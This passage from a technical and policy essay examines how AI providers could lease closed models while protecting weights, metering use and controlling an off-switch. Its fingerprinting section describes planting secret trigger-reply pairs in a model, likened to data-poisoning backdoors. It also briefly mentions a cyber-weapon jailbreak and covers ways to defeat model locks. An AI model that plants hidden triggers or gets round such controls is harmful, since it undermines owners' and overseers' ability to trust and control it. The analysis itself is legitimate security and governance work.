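(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>)(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

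Each of the two middle terms needs one number from each side, so the two sides must exchange disguised messages to compute it. They repeat this layer after layer for every token, and both must stay online throughout.

This keeps the weights secret from the borrower and the prompts secret from the provider. The provider can also count requests and stop the service by leaving the computation. But it can't hand the work over to the borrower, because it needs machines and a fast connection for every answer. A provider with those machines could run the model itself far more cheaply, so it would choose this method only for a borrower that insists on private prompts and won't accept an enclave.

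*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check hosted models, reports that an early system called PUMA needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. Most later tests have used models no larger than about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million weights. PUMA also used three parties and assumed that all of them would follow the protocol, even if they tried to learn from the messages they saw. A provider worried about theft can't safely assume that a borrower will follow the protocol.

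Newer systems do some of the work in advance. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers receive special keys before the prompt arrives, but each inference needs its own keys.

The fastest system that hides the model still needs trusted hardware. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, in which a trusted GPU disguises the numbers and sends the heavy multiplications to ordinary GPUs. When MOSAIC ran a model with 72 billion weights, the trusted side spent 43 milliseconds on each token, which would allow up to 23 tokens a second. MOSAIC hides both the prompt and the model from the ordinary GPUs, but it doesn't check their results, and it adds some noise to the answers.

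MOSAIC needs very fast links between the chips, so in a lease the trusted GPU would have to be an enclave in the borrower's building. A tamper-responding enclosure would then have to surround only one GPU and its host, instead of a server with eight GPUs. That would be an improvement, but the borrower could still attack the enclosed hardware.

### Proving which model answered

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. For a lease, the statement would be "the agreed model produced this answer to this prompt", and the weights would stay secret.

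The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. After answering a prompt, the provider writes the whole calculation as a very large system of equations and makes a short proof that they all hold. The proof relies on random checks that would almost certainly fail if even one equation were false. The borrower can therefore check the proof without repeating the calculation.

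Until recently, this was hopelessly slow for large models. In January 2025, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argued that cryptographic methods were infeasible for large, unstructured tasks of the kind people give to language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) has since weakened that argument for proofs. The company's prototype, FlashProve, handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

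| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra GPU time | 72 to 94 times that of running the model normally |

The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

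A borrower would wait longer for a single proof than the rate of 110 tokens a second suggests. Merbaum and colleagues note that FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. This is probably because the higher rate is for a GPU working on about six requests together. The borrower could read the answer immediately and receive the proof later, but would have to wait for the proof to check the answer before acting on it.

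Few customers would pay for more than 70 times the normal GPU time, but they don't need a proof of every answer. The borrower can wait until it has the answers and then pick a few at random. If the provider used a cheaper model for a share *s* of requests, the chance that *n* proofs would catch it is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The bank in the earlier example makes 420,000 requests a week. Proving one in a thousand of them means 420 proofs, which adds 7 to 9% to the GPU time. If the provider cheated on one request in a hundred, the bank would have a 98.5% chance of catching it within a week. To catch the same cheating by scoring answers, the bank would need millions of test questions.

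Some checks need less computation, but each has a drawback. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only samples of the calculation, which cuts the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds but makes cheating easier. Merbaum and colleagues' own system adds almost no work for the company running the model, but it requires public weights, so it can't be used for a closed model.

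FlashProve is also still a prototype. Its developers proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Whoever makes the proof must hold the weights. This suits a provider that runs the model itself and wants to show that it is honest, although the provider still reads the prompts. A borrower that runs the model in its own building would need a readable copy of the weights to prove anything. Even then, it could prove that it ran the model 1,000 times but not that it hadn't run it a million more, so the proofs couldn't establish its total use.

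### Hiding the model inside a program

Ideally, the borrower could run a leased program but not understand it. *Obfuscation* means rewriting a program to make its inner workings unreadable without changing what it does. Software companies have used simple versions for decades, renaming everything, adding useless steps and tangling the order of the instructions. These methods slow down thieves, but nobody can prove that they will stop them.

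Suppose the program runs the model only if the prompt carries the provider's valid signature. Cheng and colleagues point out that a borrower with the code can find this check and delete it. The obfuscation therefore has to make the check impossible to separate from the model.

The strongest form, *black-box* obfuscation, would reveal nothing beyond what a user could learn by typing inputs and reading outputs. Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can do this for every program. Their argument uses two small programs and two long random numbers, α and β:

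- Program *C* outputs β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input.
- Program *D* takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Somebody who can only type inputs will almost never guess α. To that person, *C* seems to output 0 every time, and they have no program to give *D* that would make it output 1. But somebody who has the code of *C*, however scrambled, can give that code to *D*. The scrambled version still turns α into β, so *D* outputs 1. The code therefore reveals something that the black box hid. Barak and his colleagues then built single programs whose entire secret can be recovered from any working version of the code.

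A provider therefore can't assume that a general obfuscation method will protect a model. It might still be possible to obfuscate a language model, because the programs in the argument were specifically designed to be impossible to obfuscate.

Cryptographers have therefore turned to a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. It requires that nobody can tell which of two programs was obfuscated if both are the same size and always produce the same outputs. Cheng and colleagues state a theorem that such obfuscation, if it exists for the type of model in question, would be enough to build a model that needs a valid permission for every input and resists extraction. The borrower would send the provider a hash of each prompt, the provider would sign it, and the program would then answer. The provider would do very little work and would not see the prompt. But nobody seems to have measured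 how long a language model protected in this way takes to run, and Cheng and colleagues expect the full version of their idea to need years of research.

Even a perfect lock would leave distillation possible. Cheng and colleagues also show that a borrower can train a good copy once its number of permitted answers, *N*, reaches about

*N* = *K* × (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε<sup>2</sup>

where *d* measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the borrower will accept, δ is the chance of failure and *K* is a constant. Halving the error requires four times as many answers. The provider shouldn't treat this number as a safe limit. It tells us how many answers are enough for a copy of the whole model, and a distiller who wants only its programming skills may need far fewer.

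### Why software can't count its own uses

A provider might accept something simpler, such as giving the borrower a program that runs a million times and then stops. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum studied the extreme case, a program that runs only once, and explained that software alone can't enforce that limit.

Software alone can't limit how many times a borrower runs a program, because software can be copied. This allows the same rollback attack that threatens enclaves. The borrower saves a copy of everything the provider delivered, including the hidden keys and the counter, runs the program once, and starts again from the saved copy. An enclave can detect this by checking a hardware counter, but software alone has nothing outside the copy to check. Obfuscating the counter doesn't help, because the borrower can copy it without reading it.

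Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that a very simple device can fix the problem. Their *one-time memory* does no computing. It holds two secrets, and when the user asks for one, it reveals that one and destroys the other. The provider encrypts the whole calculation so that running it requires one secret for each binary digit of the input. For each digit, the user can get the secret for 0 or the secret for 1, but never both, so the user can run the calculation on only one input.

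Running a language model this way would take very large amounts of hardware and data. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes 17 binary digits, so a 1,000-token prompt would use up 17,000 one-time memories. The encrypted calculation works only once, so every token would need a new file. For a model with 8 billion weights, that file would be about 25 terabytes, assuming around 100 basic steps for each multiplication and 32 bytes for each step.

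A metered lease must keep its count somewhere the borrower can't reset it, either on the provider's server or in hardware in the borrower's building. Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and signed permissions all rely on the provider's server, so they stop working when the connection is lost. If the count is kept in the borrower's building, the meter is only as reliable as the hardware that holds it. No advance in mathematics will let a provider limit a bank to a million offline runs of a file without such hardware.

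The trusted hardware could be much smaller than a server, though. If obfuscation became practical, a sealed device like those banks use to store valuable keys could hold a counter and sign permissions offline, while ordinary GPUs ran the obfuscated model. The provider would then have to protect only the small device from the borrower.

### Proving a breach afterwards

Some researchers have tried to build the protection into the model itself. Cheng and colleagues want models that are open, monetizable and loyal (*OML*). People could download such a model and run it locally, but the owner would be paid for each use, and the model would work only for uses the owner had approved. Signed permissions inside an obfuscated program would achieve all three.

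OML 1.0, the version they have built, is more modest. It relies on *fingerprints*, which are secret pairs of questions and replies. Before handing over the model, the owner trains it to give an unusual reply to each secret question. Attackers use the same trick, called data poisoning, to plant hidden behaviour in other people's models. A longer white paper by Cheng, Contente and colleagues sets out the procedure:

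1. The owner gives each licensed company a copy with its own set of fingerprints.
2. The company deposits money as collateral and agrees to request permission for every question from its customers.
3. Inspectors pose as customers and ask some of the secret questions.
4. If the model gives the secret reply and the company has no matching permission on record, it loses some or all of its deposit.

Separate fingerprints for each company also show who leaked a copy that turns up elsewhere.

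The chance of catching a dishonest company follows the same formula as for sampled proofs. If a company hides 5% of its requests, 100 secret questions would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. The company may also fine-tune the model, which erases some fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues put about 1,000 fingerprints into a 7-billion-weight model with almost no loss of accuracy, and found that with up to 2,000 fingerprints in the model, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. If only half worked, the same 100 questions would still have a 92% chance of catching the company.

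In slides on the project, Cheng (2025) reports embedding many more fingerprints, 24,576 in a model with 8 billion weights, again without harming its normal performance. Having more fingerprints helps because an inspector reveals each secret question by using it, and a company that recognises one can block it.

The slides list several weaknesses. Inspectors can't question a model that a company uses only in private. The owner can't take back access once it hands over the weights. A company that studies its copy may be able to spot the fingerprints, for example by noticing that the model answers a secret question with suspicious consistency. Several companies could also merge their copies to weaken the fingerprints in each.

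In the earlier deterrence calculation, fingerprints raise the chance of proving a breach but not the cost of committing one. The deposit also helps when a borrower's other assets are out of reach. If a company could gain $50 million from unreported resale and had a 92% chance of being caught, a deposit of a little over $54 million would deter it. This could work well for a company that resells the model to the public, but it would do little about a bank that copies the model and uses it internally, because nobody outside the bank could ask that copy the secret questions.

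The licensed company also takes a risk, because the owner knows all the secret replies and could invent a conversation to claim the deposit. Under a fair contract, only replies that carry the company's digital signature would count.

If a model could help somebody build a weapon, penalizing misuse afterward can't replace preventing it. Cheng likewise argues in the slides that in high-risk cases the owner can't accept even one harmful answer.

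### Models that need a key

Keyed models are meant to prevent unauthorized use. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ADALOC, a method that removes a small number of important weights and keeps them as the key. The rest of the model is useless until someone puts them back.

To lock the model, the provider sets the chosen weights to zero and stores their positions and original values as a key. An authorised user unlocks the model by writing the values back. Earlier methods tended to fail when the provider updated the model, because further training changed the weights and undid the lock. ADALOC allows updates to change only the weights in the key, so the provider can improve the model by sending a new key while the rest of the model stays unchanged and locked.

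The tests used six models, three for images and three for text. One test involved sorting pictures into 100 classes, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. After an update, the locked ADALOC model scored 1.02%, while models locked by earlier methods scored up to 87.01%. With the key, the ADALOC models did about as well as models trained normally.

These results are good, but the text models were BERT-style models that classify text and are tiny by current standards. It isn't clear how well the method would work on a large model that writes answers. A thief could also try to retrain the missing weights instead of guessing them, and one with plenty of data and computing power would have a better chance than the tests allowed for.

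A more basic problem with a lease is that the borrower needs the key to use the model, and once the borrower has restored the weights on an ordinary machine, it has the whole model. ADALOC assumes that trusted hardware will store the key and control who gets it. The method therefore protects a copy that leaks while it is locked, but encrypting the file does that with stronger guarantees.

The provider could instead keep the key weights inside a small enclave and let ordinary GPUs run everything else. But if the borrower can see the numbers going into and out of the enclave, it may be able to calculate those weights. For example, a step that multiplies its inputs by 4,000 hidden weights and adds up the results gives the borrower one equation per run. After 4,000 different runs, the borrower can solve for all the weights. MOSAIC disguises the numbers it sends out, partly to prevent this.

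The table compares the techniques with an enclave. "Count and stop" means that the provider can measure use and end it.

| Technique | Weights hidden from the borrower | Prompts hidden from the provider | Proof of the right model | Count and stop | Works offline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Yes, if the provider can check what it decrypts | Yes, but answers need extra protection | No | Yes | No | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
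| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | About 5 minutes per token in an early test |
| Zero-knowledge proof, with the provider running the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but the borrower can't check the count | No | 72 to 94 times the GPU time for each answer proved |
| Obfuscation with signed permissions | In theory | Yes | No | Yes | Only with a trusted device | No measured times |
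| OML 1.0 fingerprints | No | Yes, if the borrower runs the model | No | Catches some unreported public use; can't stop it | Yes | Almost none |
| Keyed model (ADALOC) | Only until the borrower has the key | Yes, if the borrower runs the model | No | No | Yes | Almost none |
| Enclave | Yes, unless somebody breaks the hardware | Yes, if the approved program doesn't leak | Yes | Yes, within one renewal interval | For one renewal interval | Usually 1 to 8% of throughput |

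## Who should control the off-switch, and can the borrower live with it?

In the designs so far, the provider decides when to stop a leased model, and stops it by refusing to renew the borrower's permission to use it.

The provider has good reasons to want control of the off-switch. The borrower may stop paying, or use the model for something the lease forbids. Somebody may discover a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. A court or government may order the provider to stop, and may penalize it if it can't. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would force companies to build an off-switch into their AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues against the bill.

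The borrower's first worry is coercion. Suppose it would cost a bank $20 million to replace the model behind its fraud checks. Once the bank depends on the model, the provider can demand almost $20 million extra to keep it running, and the bank is better off paying. Economists call this *hold-up*. The provider may also shut the model off by mistake, especially if it can't read the prompts and has to judge misuse from a filter whose alarms are mostly false. And the provider's government may make the decision for it, as happened in June 2026.

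### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

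David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Customers lost access to the models before anyone outside the dispute could judge who was right. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who should be allowed to use such an off-switch, and on what evidence.

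The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), and customers had the models back by 1 July. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that the order came without warning or a transition period and hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days without the models and calls for proportionate remedies. A lease could include some, such as letting the provider block one class of request or lower the token allowance while it repairs a flaw.

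A longer permission would have shortened the outage. A borrower with a seven-day permission, renewed daily, would have been without the model for 11 or 12 days instead of 18, and one with a 21-day permission would have had no outage. This assumes that the borrower ran its own machines. If an American cloud company ran them, the government could have ordered that company to stop as well.

The government may also have more legal power over a leased model than over one that customers reach through the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreigner's prompt probably doesn't count as exporting the model, because the user never sees the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. But giving a foreigner access to the weights probably does count. Moving the weights into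 a foreign borrower's building can therefore make the model easier to ban legally, although it can also make it harder to switch off technically.

Since 2016, Commerce Department rules have generally not counted sending technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient. In a lease, the recipient is an enclave, which decrypts the weights abroad without showing them to anyone. There seems to be no ruling on whether that is an export, so a provider should ask Commerce before shipping anything.

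### A borrower that would accept no veto

In the Pentagon dispute, the government was the customer. The Department of War had been using Anthropic's Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. At a meeting in February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. In March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

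The department warned in a memo that Anthropic might try to disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no way to do this. Once the department had installed a model, the company couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" it, or see the prompts. The restrictions on use were purely contractual. The department also tested each new version before using it. Its lawyers later dropped the shut-off argument and argued instead that Anthropic might send a sabotaged update. In August the court ruled that this designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

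A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that this court had also heard there was no off-switch. But the majority pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

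The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that somebody may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority required no bad motive and considered only what Anthropic did. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considered unreasonable.

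A provider with an enclave and an hourly renewal can enforce its restrictions. Anthropic benefited in California from being unable to do so, an argument that a provider with a working off-switch would lose. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a federal agency could also treat the switch itself as the security risk. The ruling concerns only which suppliers the government may exclude, so it doesn't make such leases illegal. It may also change. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that American companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Krumins and Ligon's (2026) summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November.

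Whatever one thinks of the designation, the Pentagon's basic concern is reasonable, since no army wants its software to stop during a battle because a supplier disagrees with the mission. Restricting the off-switch would solve only part of this problem, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks can do so without any signal from the provider. A borrower has to test the model on the tasks it will actually be used for to find such refusals, and then insist on keeping the exact version it tested.

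The US government treated the off-switch differently in the two disputes. In March it objected to a supplier that might turn off its model, and in June it made the same supplier turn off two models for everyone.

### Leasing to an ally

The Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023 that the United States could lease models to its allies, but it didn't discuss whether an ally could keep the model running if relations worsened. The June order applied to anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, with no exception for allies.

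American policy on exporting models has changed repeatedly since then. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export control list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, and in July ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and security measures. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary" system for testing new models before release. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used it within weeks to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. OpenAI, for example, first offered GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this shouldn't become "the long-term default".

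The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally negotiating a lease today therefore can't read the rules that may decide whether the lease can continue. There also seems to be no public agreement in which one state leases a closed model to another and limits its own power to switch the model off.

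Allies have other reasons to be cautious. In March 2025, the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, along with access to some commercial satellite images, and restored it after Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. That November, EU governments signed a declaration in Berlin calling for more European control over critical digital technology. CEPA says the June withdrawal angered Europeans too. Cornelißen adds that even when Claude runs in a customer's own data centre, AWS and Anthropic remain subject to American law, including the CLOUD Act, which can give US authorities access to data an American company controls.

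In April 2025 Microsoft tried to reassure its European customers by promising to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if necessary. A court challenge might take longer than 18 days, but the backup copies would be useful. A provider of a closed model would hesitate to offer a similar backup, because readable weights would let the borrower keep the model forever.

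*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which Chinese companies give the weights away, sell the technology around them and profit from the resulting dependence. Nobody else can switch off a model that the borrower has downloaded, but the seller could still withhold chips, cloud services or the next version. A borrowing state has to decide which of these it could most easily replace.

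### What the law says about remote disabling

Software suppliers were shutting down their customers' programs long before anyone leased an AI model. In October 1990, the cosmetics company Revlon withheld a payment to Logisticon, a small software firm, because it was unhappy with its inventory program. Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone at night and disabled the program. Revlon said this held up about $20 million of shipments over three days, and it sued. Logisticon said it had merely repossessed its own property. The companies settled, so *Revlon v. Logisticon* set no legal precedent, although the case is well known.

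In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota sided with a supplier that had remotely deactivated a farm-equipment dealer's software for nonpayment, because the contract allowed it. A year later, in *Werner v. Lewis*, a New York court awarded punitive damages against a programmer who had secretly written a law firm's software to stop working after a certain number of claims. In 1993, an English court convicted a programmer under the Computer Misuse Act for locking a client's software over an unpaid bill. A provider is much safer if the borrower has knowingly agreed to the switch in writing.

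American lawyers tried to settle the question in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law that states could adopt. Its 1999 text allowed "electronic self-help", meaning remote disabling after a breach, only under strict conditions:

- the customer had to agree separately to the term that allowed it;
- the supplier had to give 15 days' notice and describe the breach;
- the supplier couldn't use it if it had reason to know that this would seriously harm public health or safety.

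A supplier that broke these rules owed damages. In 2002 the drafters banned electronic self-help altogether. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted UCITA, both in an earlier version, so it has little direct force elsewhere. But the three conditions in the earlier version would be sensible terms for a model lease, particularly a lease to a hospital.

UCITA allowed a program to stop automatically at the end of an agreed period or after an agreed number of uses, but the supplier couldn't use that mechanism to punish a breach. A renewable permission blurs this distinction. Suppose a bank leases a model for three years and the enclave needs a new permission every 24 hours. If the provider refuses to renew over an unpaid bill, it could say that the permission expired, while the bank would say that the provider cancelled a three-year lease. A court would probably treat the three years as the agreed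 period, since a provider could otherwise avoid every limit on remote disabling by choosing a short renewal interval. No court seems to have decided this for an AI model.

The law also helps protect the lock from the borrower. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and many other countries have similar laws. But the weights may not be a copyrighted work, because American copyright requires a human author and a training program calculates the weights automatically. The serving software is easier to protect, but a borrower who copies only the weights may argue that it left the software alone. Section 1201 also exempts lawfully authorised intelligence and security work by American governments, so it may not bind the Pentagon.

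Trade-secret law suits the weights better because it protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not a human wrote it. Using an enclave is good evidence of such steps. However, American trade-secret law permits reverse engineering of an honestly obtained product, so the lease should expressly forbid opening the enclave.

### Buying time

A borrower can live with an off-switch more easily if it gets enough warning to replace the model. Suppose a bank uses a leased model for fraud checks, would lose $1 million a day without it, and needs 20 days to move to another. The bank loses about $19 million if the provider gives one day's warning, but pays only for the move if it gets 20. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as the borrower needs to replace the model, and the borrower should rehearse the move to find out how long that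 is.

The enclave should already hold a permission that covers the whole notice period, because the provider can break a contractual promise of notice or a government can override it. If the permission lasts 21 days and is renewed daily, the bank can run the model for at least 20 more days after the provider refuses to renew it or a storm or war cuts the connection. The borrower also needs evidence that the approved program contains no other way to stop the model, such as a hidden expiry date, and that the machine can restart without contacting the provider.

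This guarantee removes most of the provider's control in an emergency. A borrower with the earlier allowance of 40 million tokens a day could use up to 840 million tokens in the 21 days after the provider stopped renewing. At the price used earlier, those tokens are worth $21,000, which is minor in a billing dispute but could matter a great deal if the borrower were using the model to attack a power grid. The provider could offer the guarantee only for an older model whose misuse it can tolerate, and keep a short renewal interval for its newest one. It could also have the program switch to a smaller allowance or a stricter filter after the first day without contact.

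A long-lasting permission to run a model doesn't protect a future borrower. Once a government learns that it has to wait three weeks to stop a model, it may limit permissions to one day as a condition of the next export licence.

### Two approvals out of three

Another way to limit the switch is to share it. The provider, the borrower and a neutral arbiter each hold a signing key, and the enclave keeps running only if every renewal carries at least two valid signatures. If *p*, *b* and *a* are 1 for a party that signs and 0 for one that refuses, the renewal is valid when

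*p* + *b* + *a* ≥ 2

| Provider | Borrower | Arbiter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Signs | Signs or refuses | The model continues |
| Refuses | Signs | Signs | The model continues over the provider's objection |
| Refuses | Signs | Refuses | The model stops |
| Signs | Refuses | Signs | The permission continues, but the borrower needn't use it |

The model keeps running only if two of the three parties sign, so the provider can't stop it alone and the borrower can't keep it running alone. The arbiter can't overrule the other two when they agree, so in ordinary months its signature isn't needed. The "dual-key" nuclear missiles that Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963 followed a two-of-two rule, since both a British and an American officer had to act to launch them. Under that rule, either the provider or the borrower could stop the model alone.

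The three parties should use their keys only to approve renewals, and the enclave should hold the key to the weights. If the key to the weights were split into three shares, any two of which could rebuild it, the borrower and a corrupt arbiter could decrypt the model and keep it. New versions of the serving program should always need the provider's signature, or the borrower and the arbiter could approve a version that leaks the weights. New versions should also need a signature from the borrower or the arbiter, so that the provider can't add a new off-switch in an update. After a restart, the key broker has to follow the same two-of-three rule as for renewals. Otherwise the provider could stop the model by waiting for a power cut and refusing to release the key.

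Requiring an arbiter to agree before the provider can stop the model means fewer wrongful shutdowns but more missed dangers. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the provider tries to stop the model without a good reason, and the arbiter wrongly agrees in one such case out of ten. The chance of a wrongful shutdown falls from 5% a year to 0.5%. But if the provider recognises 95% of real dangers and the arbiter agrees in 90% of those cases, the model is stopped in 85.5% of dangerous cases instead of 95%. These figures are invented, but both rates would fall with any arbiter who sometimes refuses. A bank might gladly accept the trade. For a model that could help somebody build a weapon, the extra missed cases would be hard to defend.

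The arbiter also needs time to decide. If the provider alone controls an hourly renewal, a dangerous borrower can keep using the model for at most an hour, or 7.2 million tokens at full speed. If the arbiter keeps signing renewals for a day while it studies the evidence, the borrower has up to 25 hours and 180 million tokens. If the arbiter refuses to sign until it has decided, the provider can cut off an innocent borrower for a day just by complaining.

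A compromise is to agree on the default in advance. The arbiter's server could sign the borrower's renewals automatically during an ordinary dispute, such as one about a bill. If the provider declared an emergency, the server would stop signing for up to 72 hours, and a human panel would have to rule within that time. The provider could declare an emergency only once every three months, and would pay compensation if the panel found there wasn't one. This gives the provider sole control for up to three days, which a hospital might still find too long. The arrangement also works only with a short renewal interval, so the borrower has to give up some of its guaranteed time offline.

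Finding the arbiter may be the hardest part. It needs people who understand both cyberattacks and contracts and who will answer at any hour. Both sides have to pay it equally, and neither should be its main customer. It must protect its signing key, because a thief with that key and the borrower's help could keep the model running after the lease ended.

The arbiter's location matters as much as its honesty. If the provider and the arbiter are both American, the US government can order both to refuse, and the model stops just as it did in June. An arbiter in Switzerland could sign with the borrower and keep the model running. But American export rules can apply to American technology abroad, so the Swiss arbiter might face penalties, and Commerce might refuse to approve the lease. The Pentagon would probably also reject the arrangement, because the provider and the arbiter could still stop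 the model together.

Two friendly states might let an international body control the off-switch if they trusted it more than they trusted each other's next government. Nuclear fuel provides a precedent. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member state can buy if its normal supply fails for reasons such as a political dispute. The agency can do this because it has inspectors, a treaty behind it and decades of practice dealing with suspicious governments. No comparable body exists for AI models.
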